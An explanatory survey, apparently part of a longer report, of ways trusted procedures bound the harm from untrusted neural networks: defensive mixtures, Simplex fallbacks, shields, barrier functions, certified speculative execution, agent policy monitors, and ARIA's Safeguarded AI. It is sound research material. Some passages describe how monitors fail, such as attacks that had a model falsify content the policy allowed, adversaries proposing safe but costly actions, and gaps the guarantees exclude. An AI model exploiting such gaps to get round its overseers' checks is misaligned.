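Suppose a user estimates the average weight from 1,000 candidates, each built from 1,000 independent parts with an effective fraction of 99% per part. The typical relative error is about 10% if the procedure copies and drops candidates after each part, but about 480% if it multiplies all the weights and averages only at the end. Copying and dropping works less well when early steps barely indicate which candidates will turn out well. The procedure may then drop the ancestors of the best candidates, and the survivors may be near-copies of each other.

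### Checking after every step

Checking answers step by step can save even more work. Suppose a network builds an answer in 1,000 steps and gets each one right with probability 99%. If a checker tests only the final answer, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so the network needs about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million steps. If the checker tests each step immediately and the network repeats only the failed ones, it needs about 1,010 steps.

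The step checker does not have to catch every mistake. Suppose it accepts every good step but catches only nine mistakes in ten, and a sound final check catches the rest. About 36% of attempts then succeed, and the total is about 2,800 tries. This assumes that the checker misses mistakes at random, but a learned judge might miss the same mistake every time.

Lean's tactics allow this kind of checking, since Lean rejects an invalid step as soon as the network tries it. But a valid step may still lead to a dead end. If the 1% of steps that are bad were all valid but led to dead ends, Lean would accept them all, and the user would again need about 23,000 attempts unless the search could recognise dead ends and back up.

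When a system draws samples, checking that every step is valid doesn't ensure that the results appear with the right frequencies. Chatterjee and Diaconis analyse routes across a square grid that go only up or right, from one corner to the opposite one. On a 2 × 2 grid, the target gives each of the six routes probability 1/6. Suppose the proposer tosses a fair coin for each move until it reaches the top or right-hand side, after which only one direction remains. The route up, up, right, right then has probability 1/4, because two tosses settle it, while up, right, up, right takes three tosses and has probability 1/8. Every move is legal and every route reaches the corner, but each of the two routes that follow the edge appears twice as often as each of the other four.

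Importance weights correct this, and on an *n* × *n* grid the required number of samples grows only as the square root of *n*, even though the number of routes grows exponentially. So a larger system doesn't always need exponentially more samples. In this case the proposer's choices are usually right for most of the route, and its errors come near the end.

Speculative decoding avoids the problem more completely. It corrects every token before moving on, so a long text takes no more computation per token than a short one.

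### Limiting the loss from a bad network

None of these methods puts a limit on how badly a network can perform, but a trusted proposer can. Suppose the trusted procedure takes each candidate from the network with probability 90% and from a trusted distribution *r* with probability 10%. The candidates then follow

$$q_{\text{mix}}(x)=0.9\,q(x)+0.1\,r(x)\;\ge\;0.1\,r(x),$$

and therefore

$$\frac{p(x)}{q_{\text{mix}}(x)}\;\le\;10\,\frac{p(x)}{r(x)}.$$

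However bad the network is, no weight can exceed ten times what it would be with the trusted distribution alone. The same limit applies to exp(*D*), exp(*D*₂) and the largest weight, so the loss is at most about tenfold.

The network that proposes shape A once in a billion draws gives A a weight of 800 million. Mixing in the trusted distribution, which proposes each shape half the time, raises A's share of proposals to 5% and lowers its weight to 16. With the trusted distribution alone, the weight would be 1.6. If the network matches the target perfectly, adding the trusted proposals lowers the effective sample fraction only to 99.5%.

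Statisticians call this a *defensive mixture*. Chatterjee and Diaconis trace the use of mixtures in importance sampling to Tim Hesterberg, and note that Art Owen and Yi Zhou later combined the idea with control variates, which reduce noise by using quantities with known averages. The limit holds even if the network is hostile, provided that trusted code chooses the source of each candidate and computes both *q* and *r* for it. Using only the density of the source that produced the candidate would bring back the huge weights.

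A search for answers can give 10% of its computing time to a trusted solver and the rest to the network. If the network never succeeds, the user waits ten times as long as with the solver alone. If the network is good, the search is at most 11% slower than with the network alone. An even split reduces the worst-case slowdown to a factor of two, but also doubles the time that a good network takes.

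Computer scientists study this trade-off under the name *algorithms with predictions*. They aim for algorithms that run fast when a learned prediction is accurate and still have a guaranteed limit on running time when it is wrong. For example, binary search finds a name in a sorted list of a million in about 20 comparisons by repeatedly halving the list. A network could predict the name's position. The algorithm would start there, move toward the name in steps that double in size until it passed the name, and then run binary search on the last gap. This takes about seven comparisons if the prediction is off by eight places, and about 40, twice as many as without the network, if the prediction is as wrong as possible.

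Such limits are useful only if the trusted method is fast enough on its own. For the colouring problem at low temperature, the chain that recolours one point at a time takes exponential time, and a limit of ten times that is still exponential. If a trusted solver needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a computer that performs a billion steps per second would take about 40 trillion years, and a guarantee of finishing within 400 trillion years would have no practical use.

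In such cases the user cannot finish without the network. Using it can still be worthwhile, because one success is enough and a checker can recognise it. No trusted search was going to find the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but that proof does not indicate how long the next one will take. A user whose network has failed a thousand times on such a problem cannot tell whether it will need one more attempt or 2¹⁰⁰.

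## Checking actions one by one, with a safe fallback

A car keeps moving after its computer rejects a command, so the trusted procedure needs a fallback at every step and must reject a command early enough for that fallback to work.

### States from which the fallback still works

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it satisfies all safety constraints and operational limits. The *recoverable* states are a smaller set *R* of admissible states. If the system starts in *R*, the fallback keeps it there.

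A car is driving at *v* metres per second towards a wall *d* metres away, and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs *v*²/10 metres to stop. Every state in which the car has not passed the wall is admissible, but only those with *d* ≥ *v*²/10 are recoverable.

At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. Suppose the wall is 65 metres away and the network proposes holding that speed for one second. The car would then be 45 metres from the wall, so the trusted procedure accepts. If the network proposes the same action again, the car would end up 25 metres away, so the procedure refuses and brakes, and the car stops 5 metres short of the wall. A checker that tested only whether the car would hit the wall in the next second would have accepted the second proposal, and braking could no longer have prevented a crash.

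For the general proof, let *A* be the admissible states and *b*(*x*) the fallback's action in state *x*. Let *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) be the state that follows when the system takes action *u* in state *x*, where *w* stands for anything the controller can't determine, such as a gust of wind. The set *R* must satisfy

$$R\subseteq A\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x,b(x),w)\in R\ \text{ for every } x\in R \text{ and every } w.$$

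The trusted procedure applies a proposed action *u* only if *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) is in *R* for every *w*, and otherwise applies *b*(*x*). If the current state is in *R*, the next state is too, because the check guarantees this for an accepted action and the second condition guarantees it for *b*(*x*). A system that starts in *R* therefore stays in *R*, and so remains admissible.

The proof holds whatever the network proposes, but it assumes that *f* is true of the real world and that the sensors measure *x* correctly. Designers also have to allow for movement between checks, often by shrinking *R* by the furthest the system could travel in one time step. For the car, this is 2 metres if the procedure checks ten times a second.

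### Simplex

Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a sorting example that uses two programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow, verified one, Bubble Sort. The fast program can rearrange the list only through a verified component that prevents it from adding, deleting or changing items. A quick pass then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails, or a timer runs out first, Bubble Sort sorts the list. The output is always correct, no matter how the fast program works.

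In control, it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's trusted procedure therefore checks only whether a command might take the system outside its stability margin. It rejects any command that might and accepts the rest.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an even simpler fallback, a fixed roll-and-pull-up manoeuvre that Auto GCAS uses to stop fighter aircraft from flying into the ground.

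The fallback and the switching logic are part of the trusted base, and they must run correctly and on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if both run in every control cycle. If an operating system fault crashes either of them, the original Simplex design no longer protects the plant.

Requiring a fallback controller to be verified in advance rules out many of the best controllers, including neural networks. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks while the system runs. The system always holds a checked sequence of commands that leads to safety. It takes a new action only if the backup controller can supply another such sequence to follow it and the checker confirms that sequence. Otherwise it follows the stored sequence. Each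 sequence certifies a single action, so nobody has to trust the controller that produced it. In one case study, neural networks guided groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

### Shields

Simplex determines where a given fallback works, whereas a *shield* uses the rules to compute every state from which some safe course of action exists. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) developed shields for networks that learn by trial and error, where unsafe trials can cause damage.

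One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. An open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres a second, and users draw between 0 and 1. Whenever the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The network's task is to save energy without information about how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

The shield's designer treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst choice the model allows. A program starts with all the states that satisfy the rules and deletes any from which the environment can force a violation at the next step. It repeats this with the remaining states until it finds no more to delete. The states that remain form the *winning region*, and in each of them at least one action is sure to keep the system inside the region.

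If the network opens the valve at 93 litres, the level can rise to at most 93 + 3 × 2 = 99 litres before the valve can close again. From 94 litres, the level could reach 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. The game for this tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

A shield can give the network a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the first kind blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model.

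In a driving simulation, a network without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while one with a shield never crashed and learned faster. The shield has to stay on after training. If it replaces an unsafe action and the network gets the reward for the replacement, the network does not learn to stop proposing the unsafe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach. The model can be coarse, but it must include everything the environment might do. If the tank filled at 3 litres a second even once, the guarantee would no longer hold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model automatically and computes the shield once, before training. It can do this because its environments are simulated grid worlds whose rules are already written in software.

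### Barrier functions that a network proposes

Listing states works for a small game but not for a system whose speeds and positions vary continuously. A *barrier function* *B* instead defines the safe region with a formula, as the set of states *x* where *B*(*x*) ≥ 0. All of these states must be admissible. For the car, *B* = *d* − *v*²/10 gives exactly the recoverable states.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, set out the second requirement. In every state of the region, some permitted action *u* must satisfy

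$$\dot B(x,u)+\alpha(B(x))\ge 0,$$

where *Ḃ* is the rate at which *B* changes and *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, *B* may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so the system can't cross.

For the car, *Ḃ* = −*v* − *vu*/5, where *u* is the acceleration. Full braking, *u* = −5, makes this zero, so the requirement holds throughout the region. The same inequality can also check each command. With *α*(*B*) = *B*, at 20 metres per second and 65 metres from the wall, *B* is 25 and holding speed gives *Ḃ* = −20, which is allowed. At 45 metres and the same speed, *B* is only 5, so the car has to brake at 3.75 metres per second squared or more. The car therefore starts braking more gently than it would under a rule that switches straight to full braking.

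Finding such a formula for a complicated system is hard, so researchers train a neural network to propose one. A verifier then has to confirm that the formula meets both requirements at every state in a continuous space. Earlier verifiers used logic solvers to search for a counterexample, and Vertovec and colleagues report that this approach scales poorly with the size of the network and the number of dimensions.

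They instead divide the space into small regions and compute linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its slopes and the system's motion within each one. If the lower bound on the left-hand side of the inequality is at least zero at all of a region's corners, it is at least zero throughout the region. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the verifier splits the region and tries again. This approach let them verify larger networks than solver-based methods could.

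Recent results vary widely in scale. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) makes verification part of training, so a network whose training succeeds needs no separate check, but its test networks had only five to ten neurons per layer. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) certified a traffic model with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659. Its method can't be checking every combination of values, because even two test values per variable would give more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ combinations for the oscillators.

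It avoids this by working only with *monotone* systems, in which raising a value now never lowers any value later. In a monotone traffic model, for example, adding cars to one road never leaves fewer cars on another. The method also requires that raising a value never makes an unsafe state safe, so one check at the highest values in a region covers everything below them. Under mild assumptions, the number of simulator runs grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

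### Accepting several actions at a time

Many systems already have a reliable but slow solver that could choose every action by itself. In *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a network so that the solver runs less often. As in speculative decoding, the network quickly drafts several steps, and a trusted procedure accepts as many as it can.

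The proposer drafts, say, four actions for a household battery. A *verifier* simulates them in order and stops at the first that would break a constraint. This leaves a run of safe actions, but safe actions can still be expensive, so a second test looks at cost. A *value boundary* V̂(*s*) estimates how much the rest of the day will cost from state *s* if the solver takes over. The system accepts the longest safe run whose cost *g* satisfies

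$$g+\hat V(s_{\text{end}})\le \hat V(s_{\text{start}})+\tau\,|\hat V(s_{\text{start}})|.$$

Suppose the estimated cost at the start is 100 and the tolerance *τ* is 4%, so the limit is 104. If four actions cost 30 and the estimated remaining cost is 73, the total is 103 and the system accepts all four. If the estimated remaining cost is 76, the total is 106 and the system checks just the first three. If no run of actions passes, the solver chooses one action as the *fallback*, and the proposer drafts again from the resulting state.

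The value boundary can be a neural network, because its mistakes cost only money. Let *ε* be its largest error and *V* the true remaining cost under the solver. If the fallback steps themselves add no excess, the total cost exceeds the solver's by at most

$$\sum_{i}\tau\,|V(s_i)|+(2+\tau)\,\varepsilon\,n,$$

where *n* is the number of accepted runs and *s*ᵢ is the state in which run *i* starts. The error counts about twice per run, once for the estimate at each end, however many actions the run contains.

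Zhou and colleagues prove that the learned estimate must not also decide which actions are feasible. If a battery holds 10 units and a learned estimate of its charge can be off by 0.2, a plan that would raise the charge to 10.1 may be estimated at 9.9 and pass. A safety margin of 0.2 would prevent this only if the error could never be larger, but the limit for a trained network usually comes from measurements on examples, which don't rule out larger errors. The verifier therefore uses exact rules and does not use the value boundary.

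Six language models acted as proposers on the battery problem for 50 simulated days each, with no special training. Extra cost is relative to running the solver at every step.

| Model | Unchecked days with a violation | Extra cost, unchecked | Extra cost, checked | Solver calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 42.1% | 6.8% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 35.3% | 6.1% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 34.9% | 3.2% | 65.5% |
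| Gemma-4-E2B | 0% | 36.2% | 9.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | – | 2.0% | 53.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 98% | – | 3.2% | 66.7% |

With the checks in place, the system never carried out an action that broke a constraint. Gemma-4-12B broke constraints on 98% of days when it acted directly, but enough of its individual actions were good to save two thirds of the solver's work.

Avoiding solver calls saves more time when each call is slow. In a second problem, the system chose which generators in a power grid to run over 48 time steps, and the solver used nearly all the computing time. With Qwen3-8B as the proposer, episodes ran 2.96 times faster on average than with the solver alone, at 2.1% extra cost. A few very fast episodes raise that average, and the total time for all 50 episodes fell by a factor of 2.02.

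The language model contributes less than these figures suggest. Qwen3-8B had a tolerance of 15% in those runs. With a tolerance of 4%, it was 1.85 times as fast as the solver overall. A trivial proposer that always leaves the generators as they are was 1.79 times as fast with the same 4% tolerance, at 1.5% extra cost.

Zhou and colleagues also built an adversary that knew the verifier, the value boundary and the solver, and replanned at every step to cause violations. When its actions were executed without checks, it broke a constraint in every episode of both problems. With the checks, the system rejected all its proposals and ran the solver every time, so the attack eliminated the speedup but caused no violations.

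Other adversaries proposed actions that were safe but expensive. One such trained network raised costs on the battery problem by 57% when the system checked only feasibility, and by 1.4% when it also checked cost. On the generator problem, an adversary with no cost limit exceeded the nominal cost budget but caused no violation.

The safety proof assumes that, in every state the system can reach, the solver has a feasible action that the verifier will accept. This assumption serves the same purpose as the recoverable set. Without it, a series of individually permitted actions could lead to a state with no feasible action, so checking each action for violations would not be enough, just as it was not enough to check that the car had not yet hit the wall.

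### When the fallback is faster than the network

The fallback can also need less computation than the proposer. *Position: Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) argues that a network should not make the final decision on a problem whose constraints are explicit and take little computation to check. Its main example is Sudoku. AKOrN, the best network it discusses, solves 89.5% of puzzles with fewer given digits than its training puzzles. In the paper's design, a checker accepts the correct answers and an exact solver handles the other 10.5% of puzzles.

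Checking a grid takes less than a microsecond, running the network takes about 10 milliseconds, and the exact solver takes about 42 microseconds on the hardest puzzles. Averaged over all puzzles, the fallback adds about 4 microseconds. But sending every puzzle straight to the solver would be over 200 times faster than using the network. The gap may be wider, because AKOrN needs 4,096 samples per puzzle to reach 89.5% accuracy. The network becomes useful when the puzzle arrives as a photograph, which the solver can't read, but then the answer depends on the network reading the digits correctly.

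The specification of the checker printed in the paper is also incomplete. The checker tests whether every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9, but not whether the answer keeps the digits that the puzzle supplied. A network could return the same valid grid for every puzzle and pass each time. Checking the answer against the supplied digits would fix this.

For other problems, an exact solver may be much slower. Kong and colleagues cite a delivery problem with 100 stops, each with a time window, in which 38% of one network's routes broke a constraint. Another method, which revises its routes over up to ten rounds, reduced this to 0.03%. Guaranteeing that every route meets the constraints would still require a fallback.

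### Policy checks on software agents

A software agent is a language model that calls tools, for instance to send email, delete files or move money. The simplest fallback is to refuse the call. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves such a system safe by the same kind of induction as for the car. An approved action leads to a state that obeys the rules, and a refused action leaves the system in its previous state, which already obeyed them.

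In a test by Wu and colleagues, an agent was allowed to transfer at most 500 a day. A check that looked at each transfer separately would allow two transfers of 300. Their system keeps a running total, and a logic solver checks each new transfer against the daily limit, so the second transfer fails. In another test, reading confidential data marked the session, and the solver then blocked every attempt to reach the public internet. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision, while a language model acting as judge took about 15 seconds and gave inconsistent verdicts.

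The proof works because each action has exactly one outcome. If an action could turn out in several ways, consistency with the rules would show only that at least one outcome was safe. The proof also assumes that the structured request describes everything the tool will do.

In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) check each call with a compiled program whose important properties they proved in Lean. In their main example, an agent has to send Alice the public part of a private report once. The program tracks where the text and the address came from, so the agent can't substitute the raw report or another recipient. It deducts the single permitted attempt before the email tool runs, so a failed attempt still counts, and the system does not roll anything back.

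Writing the policy can be harder than enforcing it. Suppose an agent is allowed to delete file B once and file A once, and the program searches the permissions in that order. If somebody widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission, so the agent can no longer delete B but can now delete A a second time. Shivakumar and colleagues developed checks that detect when a revision might break an existing workflow. Out of 51 test revisions, the checks approved all 21 that broke nothing and none of the other 30. But a revision can pass the checks and still be unsafe. For example, raising an email limit from one to two breaks no workflow but allows a second email.

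The guarantees exclude a good deal:

- Shivakumar and colleagues trust the Python code that translates the policy, the labels on data sources and the behaviour of the tools. Their monitor cannot enforce a rule that the policy's author forgot.
- *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) excludes unsafe actions that the policy permits.
- *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) leaves out timing channels, malicious policy authors, supply-chain attacks and any path that bypasses the monitor. It does not secure messages between agents either.
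- Avni and colleagues exclude free-form prose from their proofs about AI outputs.

Attacks can succeed without breaking the policy. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a fixed monitor stopped every attack that broke the policy. The paper tested 156 attacks on each of two small Qwen models, and 2 succeeded against the smaller model and 12 against the larger. All 14 involved the same task, in which the attacker tried to get the model to falsify content that the policy allowed it to write. The paper leaves such content to human reviewers.

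The monitors are often unverified. *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a July 2026 review, found eleven proposed systems with formally grounded policies but none with a proof that its enforcement was correct. *Agenra*, published the following month, provides such proofs for its core.

### Where the costs become prohibitive

A formula describes the recoverable states for one car and one wall, but few systems are that simple. A table of recoverable states with 100 values for each quantity needs a million entries for three quantities. A drone has twelve quantities, which describe its position, its orientation and how fast each is changing, so its table would need 10²⁴ entries. Filling it at a billion entries a second would take about 30 million years. Barrier functions and run-time checks avoid the table, but a verifier may still have to split the state space into a huge number of regions, and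 a run-time check has to finish before the next command is due. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the main constraint on Simplex is still how designers characterise the fallback's recoverable region.

Designers can save work by using a smaller set that is easier to describe, but the system then refuses useful actions. Allowing for more possible events also makes it refuse useful actions. If the road might be icy and the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, stopping from 20 metres per second takes 100 metres instead of 40. The car has to approach the wall much more slowly, even on a dry day. If a pedestrian might step out from behind any parked van, it has to crawl past every van. If any oncoming driver might swerve at any moment, no speed is safe on a two-way road, so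 *R* contains no state in which the car is on one. To get a usable car, somebody has to decide which events to leave out, and the guarantee doesn't cover those.

Some tasks have no safe fallback. Refusing a software agent's next command is harmless only if the current situation is harmless. If an agent takes a hospital's database offline for an upgrade and its next command is refused, the doctors are left without records. The trusted procedure could require a tested way to return to a safe state before it allows the first step, as Mehmood and colleagues do with their stored sequences. This works for a database with a backup, but not for an email that somebody has already read.

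In open-ended work, such as running a company or managing an epidemic, doing nothing can be as harmful as a bad decision, and nobody can list the admissible states. Without that list, designers can't define *R*, and the trusted procedure has nothing to check an action against.

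## Guarantees about effects in the world

The rules in a shield or a payment policy concern quantities that a program can read or calculate, such as the litres in a tank or the money sent today. A rule against harming people concerns events that happen later and mostly outside the system, sometimes to people nobody thought of when writing the rule.

Suppose an AI system runs a town's waterworks and proposes switching to a cheaper treatment chemical. A program can easily check that the dose is legal, but the residents want to know whether the water will make anyone ill. To judge that, the trusted procedure needs a world model that predicts how the chemical affects the pipes, the water and the people who drink it. It also needs a specification that limits harm, such as "the chance that any child gets lead poisoning this year must be at most 1%", and a proof or an estimate that the proposal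 stays within this limit according to the model.

A sound checker can rule out mistakes in a proof, but it can't detect that the proof's model of the world is missing something. If a model of a town leaves out the town's lead pipes, a proof based on that model can still be valid.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) used the name "guaranteed safe AI" for designs that combine a specification, a model of the world and a verifier. The specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of possible outcomes. The verifier must produce a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

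They argue that testing alone can't provide this. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day. They compare the problem to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

The paper grades world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide if it worked. World models range from a black-box simulator learned from data, through causal models that experts have fully audited, to models with a formal proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics. Specifications range from the impressions of a panel of judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want. The paper ranks verifiers on eleven levels, and only the top three give strong guarantees. The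 lowest bounds the error of a finite run, the next gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and the highest adds a proof short enough for people to read.

Whether a network proposes or decides depends on these levels. If a network writes a proof about an audited model and a sound checker verifies it, the network only proposes. If the world model is a learned simulator, a network decides what will happen. One of the middle levels for specifications uses formal logic but relies on neural networks to connect words such as "injured" to physical states, so a proof shows only that the system avoids whatever those networks label an injury.

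### Programs that come with proofs

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, made a stricter proposal in 2023. As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, an ordinary program replaces the neural network in the finished system or in its most important parts. An AI system writes this program directly or extracts it from a trained network by working out which algorithm the network has learned. Checking the proof that the program meets its specification takes only a few hundred lines of code written by people, so people need to understand the checker but not the program or the proof.

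This is proof-carrying code with an AI system as the supplier, so the network only proposes. Tegmark and Omohundro also want to extend the proofs to hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the chips' physical properties. Sensors, memory and processors would each have a physics-based proof of compliance, and engineers would combine them into larger systems with their own proofs. A sensor, for example, might erase its secret keys when somebody tampers with it.

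Their early examples include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens, and an AI chip that works only in a set area or for a set time. These specifications are practical because they describe the machine. The synthesiser's proof covers only the pathogens on its list, so biologists still have to work out which ones belong there.

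### ARIA's gatekeeper

The largest attempt to build such a system came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the thesis of its £59 million programme. ARIA planned to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that lets an autonomous system act only within agreed limits.

In this plan, AI would help experts write a mathematical model of a system such as a power grid, along with a safety specification. It would also search for proofs that a controller keeps the risk below a stated bound in that model, and turn a powerful network into a controller that is easier to verify. A formally verified proof checker would check the proofs, and teams of people would audit the models. If verification of the controller failed, a backup policy with stronger guarantees but lower performance would take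 over.

The thesis suggests limiting the probability that the controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. For the waterworks, this rule would cover a child poisoned by the new chemical, but not one who falls ill because the controller failed to fix an existing leak. A town that wants protection from neglect needs a second rule.

The revised version of the thesis also allows estimates that are guaranteed correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, if they incorporate adversarial training. One possible certificate is a full record of a randomised calculation. The checker confirms that the random numbers came from a public source and that every step followed the rules. This stops a network from choosing convenient random numbers, but a valid record can still contain a badly wrong estimate. For example, a correct sampler can miss a rare molecular shape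 for a million draws.

Dalrymple hoped to persuade rival developers to use advanced AI only inside such systems until the world could defend itself against dangerous AI. To make this attractive, the thesis aimed for a wait of less than 15 years and for more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value in the meantime. Its economic model discounts future income at 5.33% a year. If developers wait *T* years and receive a fraction *α*₀ of the usual value during that time, the fraction of the total that they keep is

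$$\alpha=\gamma^T+\alpha_0(1-\gamma^T),\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{1.0533}.$$

With a ten-year wait and 16.9% of the value, they keep 66%, the figure in the thesis. At the limits of the programme's aim, a 15-year wait and 5% of the value, they keep about 49%. They would still keep 46% if safeguarded AI earned nothing during those 15 years, so in this model the length of the wait matters far more than the 5%.

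### What the programme became

ARIA abandoned the machine-learning part in November 2025, before choosing a team for its main phase. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills without a dedicated project. The agency moved the £18 million for this work into tools for writing and checking formal models.

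It also dropped a planned funding call for physical applications such as power grids, which was meant to demonstrate a safer alternative to general chat access. One reason, according to the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, was that developers had made high-risk AI openly available, contrary to the programme's original hypothesis. Some earlier projects continued, including one that modelled pharmaceutical supply chains after interviews with more than 80 people in the industry.

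Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and rewrote the thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The American military programme HACMS is a good precedent. Its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. This approach has been held back because the work of proving grows too fast with the size of the system, which Ammann's programme aims to change with AI tools. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed a rolling fund for security-critical components. Several theory projects were still active, including Giacobbe's on certificates for systems that involve chance, while others had closed.

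This change makes the guarantees narrower but easier to obtain. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of water systems and power grids. Its specification can describe which data may pass without defining harm to people. Ammann still includes physical systems and scientific models in the longer-term plan. As AI takes over the proofs, she expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit.

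### The dispute over world models

Critics of guarantees about the physical world object that harm is hard to define formally. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" has borderline cases and that measurable substitutes can fail when a system optimises for them. For example, if the waterworks' specification measures harm by counting children whose blood tests show lead, a plan could satisfy it by reducing the number of tests.

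Proponents of these guarantees reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what a system should do. They also suggest using several specifications at once and having AI systems look for cases where two of them disagree. Sometimes engineers can define safety for a whole system even when they can't define correctness for its parts. For instance, they can write a precise rule about where a car may be relative to other objects, although nobody has a formula for recognising a pedestrian in an image. These replies help most where people can agree on the result they want to prevent, and much less for harms such as bad advice.

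The second objection is that models leave out causes. The authors reply that the model should include its own uncertainty. Suppose that an action is provably safe for *n* steps according to the model, and that the model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step. The probability that the action is safe in reality is then at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if *ε* is one in a million and 37% if it is one in a thousand. The formula is useful only if someone can justify a value of *ε*. The waterworks' engineers can use a valve's past failures to estimate how often it sticks, but they have no similar record of how often they forget an entire cause.

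Another reply is that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well. But such a system needs accurate predictions only for one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything the controller might do. The system's predictions may also exist only in the parameters of a network, where no engineer can audit them.

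Missing physical data are a further difficulty, even where the laws of physics are well known. The authors' example is whether a molecule is toxic to humans, which depends on facts about human cells that physics alone can't supply. Similarly, nobody can work out from the laws of chemistry which houses have lead pipes. The model has to infer such facts from incomplete records, or treat them as unknown and require the proof to cover every possibility. The authors recommend the same treatment for human behaviour, since a model of people that is both accurate and understandable may be impossible. But a proof that has to cover more possibilities permits fewer actions, as with the car that had to allow for every swerving driver.

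The most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a plumber can read and dispute a stated assumption that all the pipes are copper, whereas the same assumption hidden in a network's parameters may go unnoticed until people fall ill. But stating an assumption does not make it true, and a proof can't make the conclusion more certain than the model it uses.

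### Bounding harm over many theories

Instead of trusting a single model, the procedure can consider many theories and weight them by the evidence. If *P*(*T*) is the prior of theory *T* and *P*(*D*|*T*) is the probability that it gives to the data *D*, its posterior is

$$P(T\mid D)=\frac{P(T)\,P(D\mid T)}{\sum_{T'}P(T')\,P(D\mid T')}.$$

Let theory A be that the town has no lead pipes, with a prior of 99%, and theory B that some old pipes contain lead that the new chemical would dissolve, with a prior of 1%. One test of tap water has found a trace of lead. The probability of this result is 10% under A, because laboratories make mistakes, and 50% under B. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding probability gives 0.099 for A and 0.005 for B, so B's posterior is 0.005/0.104, or 4.8%.

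*h*(*a*, *T*) is the probability that action *a* causes harm if theory *T* is true. If this is 0.1% under A and 60% under B for the switch to the new chemical, the weighted average over both theories is about 3%. This exceeds the 1% limit, so the procedure rejects the switch.

An average can still be far below the true risk, because only one theory is true. If B is true, the risk is 60%. A more cautious procedure uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The products are about 0.001 for A and 0.029 for B, so the procedure reports B's 60%.

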